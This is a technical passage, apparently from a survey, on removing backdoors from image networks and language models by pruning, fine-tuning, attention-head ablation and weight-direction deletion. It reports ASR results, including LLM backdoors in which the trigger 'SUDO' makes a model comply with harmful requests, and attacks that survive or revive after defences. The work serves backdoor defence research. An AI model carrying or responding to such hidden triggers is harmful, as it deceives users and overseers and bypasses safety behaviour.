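Liu and colleagues suggested that a trigger could work without dormant neurons by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or by making a neuron fire more strongly than usual. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on ordinary images and 10 on triggered ones, and the next layer produces the payload when it receives more than 5. That neuron alone controls the payload, but pruning by clean activation would keep it because it is active on ordinary images. So a backdoor that survives this pruning may still be small,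 if it uses neurons that are also active on clean inputs.

Many backdoors seem to be between full separation and full sharing. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences for image networks, listed the *k* most active neurons in the next-to-last layer for clean inputs and again for triggered inputs. They defined a separation ratio as

1 − (number of neurons on both lists) / (number of neurons on at least one list).

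The ratio was 0.03 for a network without a backdoor and between 0.54 and 0.65 for six kinds of backdoor. Because the two lists have the same length, the backdoor values mean that roughly 52% to 63% of the neurons most active on triggered inputs were also among the most active on clean inputs.

The separation ratio is a poor guide to whether pruning will work. In tests by Pang and colleagues, pruning followed by fine-tuning lowered the ASR of a simple fixed-patch backdoor by 82.9 percentage points, from 93.3%. Two other attacks started at 100% and lost only about 27 points each, even though their separation ratios, 0.61 and 0.64, were slightly higher than the simple patch's 0.59. A neuron can be missing from the list of the most active neurons on clean inputs and still be far from dormant. Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two resistant attacks are trained, which is by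 optimising over all the neurons instead of a selected few.

How well pruning works may also depend on the payload. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) considers backdoors with several target classes, where the wrong answer depends on the input's true class. The network then has to recognise a triggered input much as it recognises a clean one, and the paper argues that pruning fails because both use the same parts of the network. This explanation can't be complete, because the speech backdoor had such a payload (each spoken digit became the next one), and pruning still cut its ASR from 77% to 13%. A network can use the same parts to recognise the digit in clean and triggered inputs but keep a separate detector for the trigger, and deleting that detector is enough to stop the payload. For a more flexible payload, in which the attacker chooses the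 target class for each input, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) found in *Marksman Backdoor* that pruning dormant neurons lowered clean accuracy considerably more than the ASR at every level of pruning.

### Why fine-tuning misses dormant neurons

A defender could also skip the pruning and simply fine-tune the network on clean data, hoping that it forgets the trigger. For a neuron that stays dormant on all the clean data, this can't work directly. Write the neuron's output as *a* = ReLU(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is its input, *w* its input weights and *b* its constant. Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss *L*, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. For the input weights, the gradient is

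∂*L*/∂*w* = (∂*L*/∂*a*) *x* if *w*·*x* + *b* > 0, and 0 otherwise.

A dormant neuron is in the zero case, so its input weights don't change. Its output weights don't change either, because their gradient is proportional to *a*, which is also zero. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on this neuron, so training on clean examples leaves it unchanged, and it can still respond when the trigger appears.

Liu and colleagues therefore combined pruning with fine-tuning and called the result fine-pruning. Pruning deletes the dormant neurons that fine-tuning would miss, and fine-tuning then repairs the damage to clean accuracy. If the backdoor shares its neurons with clean behaviour, pruning deletes only idle neurons, but fine-tuning can change the shared ones because they are active on clean data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) under each defence.

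| Network | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces | Shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points under the combined defence, and in the traffic-sign networks it rose.

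The ordinary speech and traffic-sign backdoors fit the explanation fairly well, since fine-tuning alone left much of the ASR in place and adding pruning removed most of the rest. The ordinary face backdoor doesn't fit, because it had clearly visible dormant neurons, yet fine-tuning alone cut its ASR from 100% to 0% with no loss of clean accuracy. Perhaps those neurons fired weakly on some clean images, which would give them small gradients instead of none. Fine-tuning may also have changed earlier layers, so that the signal from the sunglasses no longer reached the neurons. A low average activation therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive fine-tuning on clean data.

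Fine-tuning also means the combined figures can't be used to count neurons. It can change every weight that is active on clean data, so the fall from 77% to 2% can't be attributed to the pruned neurons. Estimating a removal set requires measuring the ASR after pruning and before any fine-tuning.

### Clean-label triggers in spiking networks

The poisoned examples described so far had false labels. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The network can still learn to associate the trigger with that class.

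*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) tested such triggers in spiking neural networks. A spiking neuron adds up its input over time and emits a pulse when the total crosses a threshold, so the timing of the input matters as well as the amount. The data came from sensors that record each change of brightness at a pixel as a separate event. The trigger changed the timing of events but not their number at each pixel, so a triggered recording summed over time was identical to the clean one.

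The researchers used three datasets and two network designs, one convolutional and one a small transformer. For each of the six combinations, they trained three networks from different random starting points. They ranked the neurons in the next-to-last spiking layer by average firing rate on 2,000 clean samples, then pruned them in batches of about 1% of the layer, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had dropped by 4 percentage points. This is close to the 2018 procedure without the fine-tuning.

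| Dataset | Network | Fall in ASR (percentage points, ± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 0 ± 0 |
| Handwritten digits | Transformer | 0 ± 0 |
| Hand gestures | Convolutional | 25 ± 14 |
| Hand gestures | Transformer | 0 ± 0 |
| Objects | Convolutional | 12 ± 11 |
| Objects | Transformer | 28 ± 27 |

The ASR didn't change in three of the six cases. The largest average drop was 28 points, but its standard error was about as large, so it is not good evidence that pruning helped. One of the unchanged cases, the gesture transformer, is a rather poor example of a hidden backdoor because poisoning had already lowered its clean accuracy from 93% to about 70%. The two digit networks are more convincing examples because their clean accuracy stayed within about two points of their clean baselines.

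Riaño and colleagues conclude that the network learns the trigger in neurons that also process clean inputs. They argue that a clean-label attacker doesn't modify the weights, so the network has to use neurons that clean samples already use. But an attacker who poisons data with false labels doesn't modify the weights either, and the networks of Gu and colleagues developed dedicated trigger neurons under that kind of attack. A more likely reason for the overlap is that each poisoned example also contains the genuine features of the target class, so training can strengthen the trigger and those features together.

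Sharing is a plausible explanation for the result, but the researchers inferred it from the failure of pruning and did not measure which neurons the trigger activates. Comparing firing rates on clean and triggered recordings would test it. So would fine-tuning, which they left out because they expected it to restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. The 2018 results suggest it could remove the backdoor too, since fine-tuning updates neurons that are active on clean data, and on its own it cut the success rate of the shared-neuron backdoor for faces from 99.8% to 0%. If the spiking networks share neurons in the same way, fine-tuning on clean recordings might weaken the trigger considerably.

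Pruning gives a similar result for a second clean-label attack, described in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026). The ASR stays high over a wide range of pruning and falls clearly only after many neurons have been removed, by which time clean accuracy has also dropped substantially. Neither result measures the backdoor's size, because a trigger that survives the pruning of dormant neurons could depend on anywhere from two to two hundred of the neurons that are active on clean inputs.

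### Transformers and vision-language models

Dormancy pruning depends on having many idle neurons to delete, and some newer networks have few. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) applied it to a vision transformer, ranking the MLP neurons of all 12 layers together. The procedure stopped after deleting 644 neurons, or 3.49% of those ranked, because clean accuracy had fallen from 78.88% to 74.36%. In the 2018 experiments, deleting 68% or more of a layer barely reduced clean accuracy. The two results aren't fully comparable, since the older experiments pruned only one layer and the transformer ranking covered the whole network. Still, a defender who stops at 3.49% has tested very little of the network, so if the backdoor survives, the defender learns almost nothing about how many neurons it uses.

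Results vary widely for vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried fine-pruning on two such models, with six kinds of attack and two tasks. The remaining ASR ranged from 0% to 99.8%, with no consistent pattern in which attacks it stopped. For a simple patch trigger in an image-captioning task, fine-pruning left an ASR of 0.59% in LLaVA-1.5 and 96.88% in Qwen3-VL. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL without pruning left a lower ASR, 58.98%. How well pruning removes the same kind of trigger can therefore depend heavily on the model, so dormancy isn't a property of the trigger alone.

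Yang and colleagues also described these backdoors using a much smaller unit, a single direction in the change to the weights. They split the change that backdoor training made to each weight matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. They did the same for a model trained on clean data and compared the leading directions of the two. Most were within 30 degrees of each other, but in each attack one direction was more than 70 degrees away from any direction in the clean model.

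Deleting the part of the weight change along such directions brought the ASR to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. When the researchers instead kept only that part in LLaVA-1.5, the ASR was low. The trigger-specific directions are therefore not enough to run the backdoor, because the payload also depends on changes that look like ordinary training. A direction generally combines many of a layer's inputs, so even a backdoor that occupies one direction may have no small set of neurons that a defender could prune.

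## Pruning by sensitivity to the trigger, and sparse subnetworks that keep it

Inactivity is only an indirect sign that a neuron belongs to a backdoor, so later defences look for neurons where a small disturbance has an unusually large effect. These defences delete far fewer neurons than those based on inactivity.

### Disturbing neurons to set off the payload

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that a backdoor can activate without its trigger. They multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to maximize the error on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a normal network under changes of the same size, and they gave most of the misclassified images the attacker's label. Poisoning had made that class larger in the training data, so Wu and Wang trained a second normal network on equally unbalanced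 data. This network was hardly more sensitive than the first normal network.

The toy networks from earlier show how this can happen. In network A, raising the hidden neuron's input weights by 40% and shrinking its constant by 40% turns ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) into ReLU(1.4*x*₁ + 1.4*x*₂ − 0.6). When an input has only one of the two features, the neuron now outputs 0.8 and the total is 9.6, above the threshold of 5, so the payload appears. The same change to all twelve neurons of network C also gives 9.6. Disturbing many neurons at once can therefore expose redundant neurons that would have no effect if ablated one at a time.

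Adversarial neuron pruning turns this into a defence by learning a mask *m*, a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron that multiplies its weights. Write *L* for the error on clean images, *w* and *b* for the weights and constants, and *p* and *q* for the relative changes. The mask minimises

λ *L*(*m*·*w*, *b*) + (1 − λ) max *L*((*m* + *p*)·*w*, (1 + *q*)·*b*),

where the maximum is over all *p* and *q* between −*r* and *r*. The first term protects clean accuracy, and the second penalises neurons through which a disturbance does harm. Wu and Wang set λ to 0.2 and *r* to 0.4, used 500 clean images, and alternated between two steps:

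1. Move *p* and *q* in the direction that increases the error.
2. Adjust *m* to reduce the whole expression.

After 2,000 rounds, they pruned every neuron whose mask was below 0.2. They did no fine-tuning, so the change in ASR comes from the pruning alone. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
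|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 100.0% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Noise blended over the image | 100.0% | 0.5% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| Different pattern for each image, one target class | 98.5% | 0.9% | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| Different pattern for each image, each class becomes the next | 92.9% | 0.9% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| Corner patches, clean-label | 99.9% | 4.0% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| Sine wave, clean-label | 94.3% | 0.3% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

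For the blended-noise trigger, the method removed 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, or 4.8%. But the count depends on the search settings. With two other settings, it removed 188 neurons and left an attack success rate of 13.4%, and removed 296 and left 31.3%. The set of 296 probably included many irrelevant neurons and missed some that mattered to the backdoor. Wu and Wang also suspect that long searches remove some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor, since normal networks also have a few sensitive neurons.

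An experiment on handwritten digits shows how far a count can be from the minimum. Wu and Wang used a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before its output. Its attack success rate was 99.99% and its clean accuracy was 99.34%. They ran the search on the whole network, then on each kind of layer separately.

| Layers searched | Neurons pruned | ASR after | Clean accuracy after |
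|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 of 560 | 0.32% | 99.22% |
| Convolutional only | 2 of 48 | 0.43% | 99.04% |
| Fully connected only | 150 of 512 | 4.42% | 92.48% |

Two channels were enough to disable the backdoor, so the eight found by the wider search were not a minimum set. The trigger's signal apparently passes through a narrow stage early in the network and spreads over many neurons later. In a second, fully connected network, the search pruned 560 of 2,000 neurons, which cut the ASR to 1.93% and clean accuracy from 98.08% to 93.86%. Reports of a digit backdoor's size therefore need to state the architecture and the layers searched.

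### Measuring how far the trigger moves each channel

A researcher who has the trigger can measure its effect on each channel directly. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define trigger-activated change as

TAC = average over images *x* of ‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)‖,

where *F* is the channel's map of activations, *x*′ is the same image with the trigger added, and ‖·‖ is the length of the difference, the square root of its summed squares. In some layers of a backdoored ResNet-18, a few channels had far higher values than the rest.

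A defender usually lacks the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only the weights. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A channel that responds strongly to a small patch should have a high one. Its exact value is hard to compute, but it can't exceed the channel's own largest stretching factor multiplied by those of all the layers before it. Channels in the same layer share the earlier factors, so the method compares only σₖ, the stretching factor of channel *k*'s own weights. It prunes the channel if

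σₖ > μ + *u* *s*,

where μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of these factors in the layer. The threshold *u* was 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in more classes.

Zheng and colleagues don't report how many channels they removed, but the pruning rule limits the number. In any list of numbers, at most 1/(1 + *u*²) can be more than *u* standard deviations above the mean. The method can therefore prune at most 10% of a layer's channels when *u* is 3 and about 4% when *u* is 5, and will usually prune much less. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and clean accuracy from 63.43% to 62.39%. The most resistant trigger on both datasets varied from image to image and kept an ASR of about 9 to 10%.

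In the same tests, adversarial neuron pruning failed on a patch that turned each class into the next, leaving an ASR of 86.2%. It also left 87.0% on Tiny ImageNet for a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. The change of class can't be the whole reason for the first failure, because Wu and Wang's own tests include a backdoor with that payload, and there the method worked. (Three of the seven CIFAR-10 results for adversarial neuron pruning in this comparison match those of another defence to the second decimal in both accuracy and ASR. This looks like a copying error, so the method's average there is unreliable.)

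A large trigger-activated change shows that a channel responds to the trigger, but not that the payload depends on that channel. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested dependence by deleting one filter at a time and recording how much the error rose on clean inputs and on triggered inputs. For triggered inputs, an error means that the payload fails to appear. Some filters mattered for only one behaviour, some for neither, and some for both.

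Li, Jiang and Yi also found that backdoor filters tend to have larger weights than clean filters that are equally important to clean accuracy, which helps explain why a score based only on weights can find them. But DFST and LIRA, two attacks that manipulate training more closely, can put the backdoor in filters with small weights, where such a score is likely to miss it.

### Where these defences stand now

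Both methods are now mainly baselines. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents a new attack and includes both among its four pruning defences, along with fine-pruning. Pruning has been less successful in language models. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared several methods and found that even after the best ones, the trigger still flipped the label on about 28% to 32% of inputs, with clean accuracy around 92%.

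Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran about 2,800 experiments. They found that more than 73% of defences had been evaluated on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, only one of the defences they tested kept both a low ASR and useful clean accuracy, and it works by selecting clean data before training. They didn't test the two pruning methods above, but the result is a reason to be careful about removal sets measured on CIFAR-10.

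### Pruning until only the trigger works

Instead of deleting the backdoor, one can delete everything else. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, pruned individual weights in rounds:

1. Train the network on the poisoned data.
2. Delete the 20% of remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Return the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and train again.

After *n* rounds, a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the weights remains, which is about 10% after 10 rounds, 1% after 21 and 0.05% after 34. Chen and colleagues tested each subnetwork after deleting weights and before any retraining.

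Clean accuracy and the ASR both stayed high until about 90% of the weights had been removed. Moderate pruning by weight size is therefore a poor defence. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that retrieves documents for search, where the backdoor still worked after pruning 30% of the weights and fine-tuning on clean data. Beyond 99%, clean accuracy fell much further than the ASR. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a coloured patch as the trigger, a subnetwork with 0.05% of the weights had an ASR of 94.49% but a clean accuracy of only 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so 0.05% would be around 135.

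Chen and colleagues call this subnetwork a "winning Trojan ticket", after the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could match its accuracy if trained alone. Deleting 40% of the weights per round doesn't produce one. Neither does deleting weights at random, so the choice of weights matters. Keeping the largest ones probably favours a backdoor for the reason Li, Jiang and Yi found.

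The 135 weights got their values from repeated retraining with most of the network already missing, so they can't be treated as a sufficient set of the original network. The result shows that so few weights can hold the rule linking patch to label, but the original network may have spread that rule over many more. Chen and colleagues also obtained such subnetworks by doing all the pruning in a single step, so repeated rounds of retraining aren't essential.

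A sufficient set also has to leave the payload off when the trigger is absent, and the two percentages don't show that it does. A network that gave every image the attacker's label would have a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%, which is close to what Chen and colleagues measured. Zheng and colleagues saw the ASR return to 100% for some attacks when they pruned nearly all the channels, although such a network can hardly be recognising a trigger. Checking for this requires the share of clean images to which the subnetwork gives the attacker's label, which is missing.

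There is some indirect evidence that the subnetwork does respond to a pattern. For each label, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest patch that would make the subnetwork give that label to images of random noise. The patch for the attacker's label was the smallest, but it was not empty, as it would be if the subnetwork always gave that label. When they pruned a network trained on clean data in the same way, no label had an unusually small patch.

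Ten steps of fine-tuning on the poisoned data lowered the subnetwork's ASR. Chen and colleagues infer that the pattern of surviving connections encodes most of the backdoor, but the result seems to suggest the opposite, since fine-tuning kept that pattern and changed only the values of the weights. They also use the instability as a detector, by checking whether the error rises along a straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning. The detector gave a false signal in 2 of 10 runs on clean data and failed to locate the subnetwork in 3 of 10 runs with a clean-label trigger. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) extends the general idea by extracting a model that keeps the backdoor but suppresses clean behaviour, then using that model to detect and remove the backdoor.

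### Moving a backdoor by changing the training

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, tried to control where a backdoor forms. They divided a 14-layer image classifier into a stem of early layers and a head made up of the last three. During training on poisoned data, they attached a second head to reconstruct the original image from the stem's output. They trained the whole network to minimise the classification error plus a multiple of the reconstruction error. They then discarded both heads, froze the stem, and trained a new classification head on a small clean dataset.

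Reconstruction is meant to force the stem to preserve what is in the picture, so that the link between the trigger and the wrong label has to form in the head. Leaving out the reconstruction task but still replacing the head tests this.

| Trigger | ASR with new head, ordinary training | ASR with new head, reconstruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, invisible to people | 99.99% | 0.72% |
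| Watermark | 51.87% | 12.01% |
| Sine wave, clean-label | 26.96% | 0.01% |
| Patch, clean-label | 45.81% | 5.37% |

After ordinary training, the stem's output for a car with the faint pattern resembled its output for an aeroplane, so even a new head trained only on clean images gave the attacker's label. With the reconstruction task, the stem's output for triggered cars stayed close to its output for clean cars. The architecture, data and trigger were the same in both cases, so the location of the backdoor depended on the training objective. The location also depended on the trigger, since replacing the head after ordinary training removed much of the sine-wave backdoor but almost none of the faint-pattern one.

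The stem presumably still carries information about the trigger, because it has to help reconstruct triggered images too, but the use of that information to choose a label moved into the head. With the standard layer widths for this network, the head's three layers contain about two-fifths of the weights. When Wang and colleagues reduced the head to the final layer alone, the ASR stayed above 96% on all four attacks they tried. Abad and colleagues later found that the method's effectiveness also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reduced the ASR to about 7% in a convolutional network but only to about 51% in a vision transformer.

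### Whether the payload comes back

A low ASR after pruning shows that the payload has stopped, but much of the circuit that produced it may remain. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) cut weights between the trigger's input features and the first hidden layer of a small intrusion-detection network. They report that this eliminated the backdoor without harming normal performance. Such a cut can stop the trigger from reaching later layers while leaving those layers intact.

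Further training can reveal what remains of a backdoor after a defence. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image networks that several defences had apparently repaired and briefly trained them on a small dataset in which only a few images carried the trigger. The payload returned quickly, and in networks treated with adversarial neuron pruning, the attack success rate recovered to about 82% on average.

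Network C shows how this can happen even after a correct removal. Seven of the mechanism's twelve neurons form a minimum removal set, but the contributions of the other five still add up to exactly the threshold, so a tiny increase in one output weight would bring the payload back.

A backdoor could also return quickly after pruning because triggers are easy to learn, and a few examples might be enough to teach one to any network. A researcher can test this by giving the same training to a network that never had the backdoor. If its ASR rises just as fast, the quick return is no evidence that any of the backdoor survived the pruning. Min and colleagues ran this control, and the ASR of the clean networks stayed low, so easy learning alone doesn't explain their result.

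They also retrained networks that they had repaired by fine-tuning on the real trigger with correct labels. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, retraining raised the average ASR of these networks only from 1.34% to 2.22%. This control is weaker because such a repair may teach the network to ignore the trigger, which goes further than removing the backdoor.

Even the clean network is an imperfect match, since it has all its neurons and has never learned a trigger. One could prune it by the same method before the extra training, or try to teach the pruned backdoored network a new trigger of the same kind. If the backdoored network learned the new trigger as fast as the old one returned, pruning would have left a general ability to learn triggers quickly rather than part of the old trigger's circuit.

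Min and colleagues also revived the backdoor without changing any weights, by adding a second pattern to triggered images. This raised the ASR by about 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean networks. This is further evidence that something specific to the trigger survives, but they trained the pattern generator not to work on a properly repaired network, which accounts for some of the difference.

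In vision-language models, Yang and colleagues found that a small amount of renewed poisoning restored a high ASR after either fine-pruning or pruning by channel Lipschitzness. The ASR rose much more slowly in models from which they had deleted the trigger-specific directions in the weight change. The comparison didn't include a clean model, so it can't show how fast a model with no backdoor would have learned the trigger. But all the models received the same poisoned data, so the difference suggests that the pruned ones had kept more of the original backdoor.

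## Ranking and removing attention heads in language models

A language model with seven billion parameters has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons but only about a thousand attention heads, so a researcher can test every head separately. Heads are also worth testing because they carry the trigger's effect to the position where the model writes its answer.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, ranked the attention heads of backdoored models and switched off those with the highest scores. They report that switching off about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%, though this holds for two of the six backdoored models they tested.

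### Scoring heads on clean prompts

The method has three steps:

1. Run the backdoored model on 96 triggered prompts and average each head's output at the last token. Call this average *ā*ₕ for head *h*.
2. Run the model on a clean prompt *x*, replace the output of head *h* with *ā*ₕ, and measure how much likelier the payload becomes. Repeat for many clean prompts and average the results.
3. Rank the heads by this score, set the outputs of the top ones to zero, and measure the ASR on triggered prompts.

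If the payload *y* is *n* tokens long, the score is

score(*h*) = average over *x* of [ P(*y* | *x*, with *ā*ₕ substituted)^(1/*n*) − P(*y* | *x*)^(1/*n*) ].

The *n*th root converts the probability of the whole payload into a typical probability per token, which makes long and short payloads comparable. Since the researcher already knows the payload's text, the model can compute the probability of every payload token in one pass instead of generating an answer token by token.

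This is activation patching with averages, so a high score doesn't mean that the payload depends on the head. In one of the Llama-2 models, substituting the average of a single head in layer 30 raised the payload's probability per token by about 20%, but zeroing the eight highest-ranked heads in that model left the ASR at 99.2%. A head so close to the output may just write the payload's words, which other heads can also do.

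A head's average output includes whatever the head outputs on every prompt, with or without the trigger, although Yu and colleagues say that averaging leaves a pattern due only to the backdoor. Substituting an average over clean prompts would show how much of the score comes from this constant output.

### Results for six backdoors

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Each addition had rank 16, meaning it was the product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 16.

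They planted three backdoors in each model. In the label backdoor, extra sentences around a news article make the model assign it the wrong category. In the refusal backdoor, "Current year: 2024" at the start of an instruction produces a fixed apology. In the jailbreak backdoor, the word "SUDO" somewhere in a harmful request makes the model comply. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the top-ranked heads are zeroed.

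| Model | Backdoor | 0 heads | 4 heads | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Label | 100.0% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.8% | 39.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 100.0% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
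| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.9% | 73.4% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Zeroing 32 heads reduced the attack success rate by more than 90% for the label and jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2, by 67% for Qwen's label backdoor, by about 30% for two others, and by 9% for Qwen's refusal backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version of this work presented at ICML in 2026, still gives the reduction as over 90% in its abstract.

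For Qwen's refusal backdoor, zeroing another 16 heads raised the ASR from 82.4% to 90.6%. The ranking scores each head separately, so the top 32 may not be the best 32 to remove together. Learning a mask over all the heads at once avoids this problem. The label results also seem to rest on only 62 inputs, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/62. Each input would then account for 1.6 percentage points.

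The ablation results lack a comparison with randomly chosen heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, include such a control in their study of ordinary tasks. They ablate a random set with the same number and types of components, and count only the damage beyond what that causes. For a backdoor, the equivalent measure would be

(ASR with random heads ablated − ASR with chosen heads ablated) / original ASR.

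### Converting heads into parameters

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, so 32 heads are 3.1% of the total. Each head has four blocks of 4,096 × 128 weights, or about 2.1 million parameters. The 32 heads contain about 67 million parameters, or 1% of the model.

Qwen2.5-7B has 784 heads, 28 in each of its 28 layers, so 32 heads are 4.1% of the total. Each group of seven heads shares some weights. If each head counts for a seventh of the shared weights, the 32 heads have about 34 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model. Of the two sets, Qwen's is therefore the larger share of heads but the smaller share of parameters.

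Neither figure measures how much the backdoor added. The LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-2 used rank 16 on all seven weight matrices in each layer, which gave it about 40 million trainable parameters, fewer than the 32 heads contain. Those parameters also had to fit the clean examples, and about 58% of them were in the MLPs, which a count of heads leaves out.

MLPs can be essential to a backdoor. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) describes toy transformers of 338,000 parameters in which replacing the output of any single MLP with its average stopped the payload. The backdoor also needed attention heads, but these could stay unchanged from the clean model. A head can therefore belong to a removal set because it carries information the backdoor uses, even if backdoor training never changed it.

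### Controlling the payload with one vector

Yu and colleagues also summed the averages *ā*ₕ of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector". They added this vector to the residual stream of clean prompts, or subtracted it from the residual stream of triggered prompts, at the last token in one layer. The table gives the result for the best layer in each case.

| Model | Backdoor | ASR without trigger, vector added | ASR with trigger, vector subtracted |
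|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Label | 48.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 66.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 85.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Label | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 48.1% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 26.6% | 55.9% |

Without the vector, the ASR on clean prompts was zero in all six models. This experiment does include a random control. Vectors built from 32 random heads raised the ASR on clean prompts to at most 6.7% and lowered it on triggered prompts by at most about 10 points, so the ranking does find heads with a special connection to the payload.

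For Qwen's refusal backdoor, subtracting the vector built from 32 heads left an ASR of 25%, while zeroing those heads left 90.6%. Zeroing removes only what those heads write, so other heads can still supply the signal. Subtraction applies the outputs of heads from many layers at a single layer, where it can push the residual stream past its normal value and cancel contributions from heads outside the set. The vector controls the payload well, but its success doesn't show that the 32 heads are a removal set.

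### Refusals in other words

Yu and colleagues measured the attack success rate of the refusal backdoor by searching the answers for one exact apology. In 2026 an independent researcher repeated this part of the work on both models, using test prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data. A language model graded each answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. The researcher checked 280 of the grades by hand and found that about 95% were right.

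In Llama-2, zeroing 32 heads cut the share of answers with the exact apology from 99.6% to 65.2%. But the model still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts, and in 58 of 256 answers it had switched to some variation of "We are sorry". Counting only exact apologies therefore overstated the success rate, giving about 30% instead of about 1%.

No number of ablated heads weakened the trigger without damaging clean behaviour. In Qwen, ablation restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones. Qwen's answers to clean prompts got worse once two heads were zeroed, while the exact apology became less common only from four heads onwards. In Llama-2, only zeroing 32 heads had any effect on the trigger, and it also made clean answers worse. Ablation also made the models refuse some harmless requests that had no trigger.

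The researcher measured the backdoor vector's success by comparing good answers before and after:

remaining effect = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share expected without the trigger).

| Model | Good answers expected | Good answers after subtraction | Reduction by exact apology | Reduction by good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 65.6% | 30.5% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% | 75% | 28% |

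Relying on the exact-string measure would also lead to choosing the wrong layer. In Llama-2, the measure was lowest when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were the same apology without the words "I am". Subtracting at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as subtracting at layer 20.

The counts varied between training runs even by the original measure. With 32 heads zeroed in Qwen, the ASR was 80.9% in the reproduction and 90.6% in the original. The ASR rose between 8 and 16 zeroed heads in the reproduction, but between 16 and 32 in the original. A ranking from one fine-tuned copy may therefore not give the right count for another, even with the same data and trigger.

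### What a removal set has to restore

A removal set should make the model treat a triggered prompt as it would treat the same prompt without the trigger. Stopping one string isn't enough. Let *G*₀ be the share of clean prompts that the model answers acceptably before any ablation. After ablating a set *S*, let *G*ₜ be the share for triggered prompts and *G*꜀ the share for clean ones. Then *S* is a removal set only if

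*G*ₜ ≥ *G*₀ − δ and *G*꜀ ≥ *G*₀ − δ.

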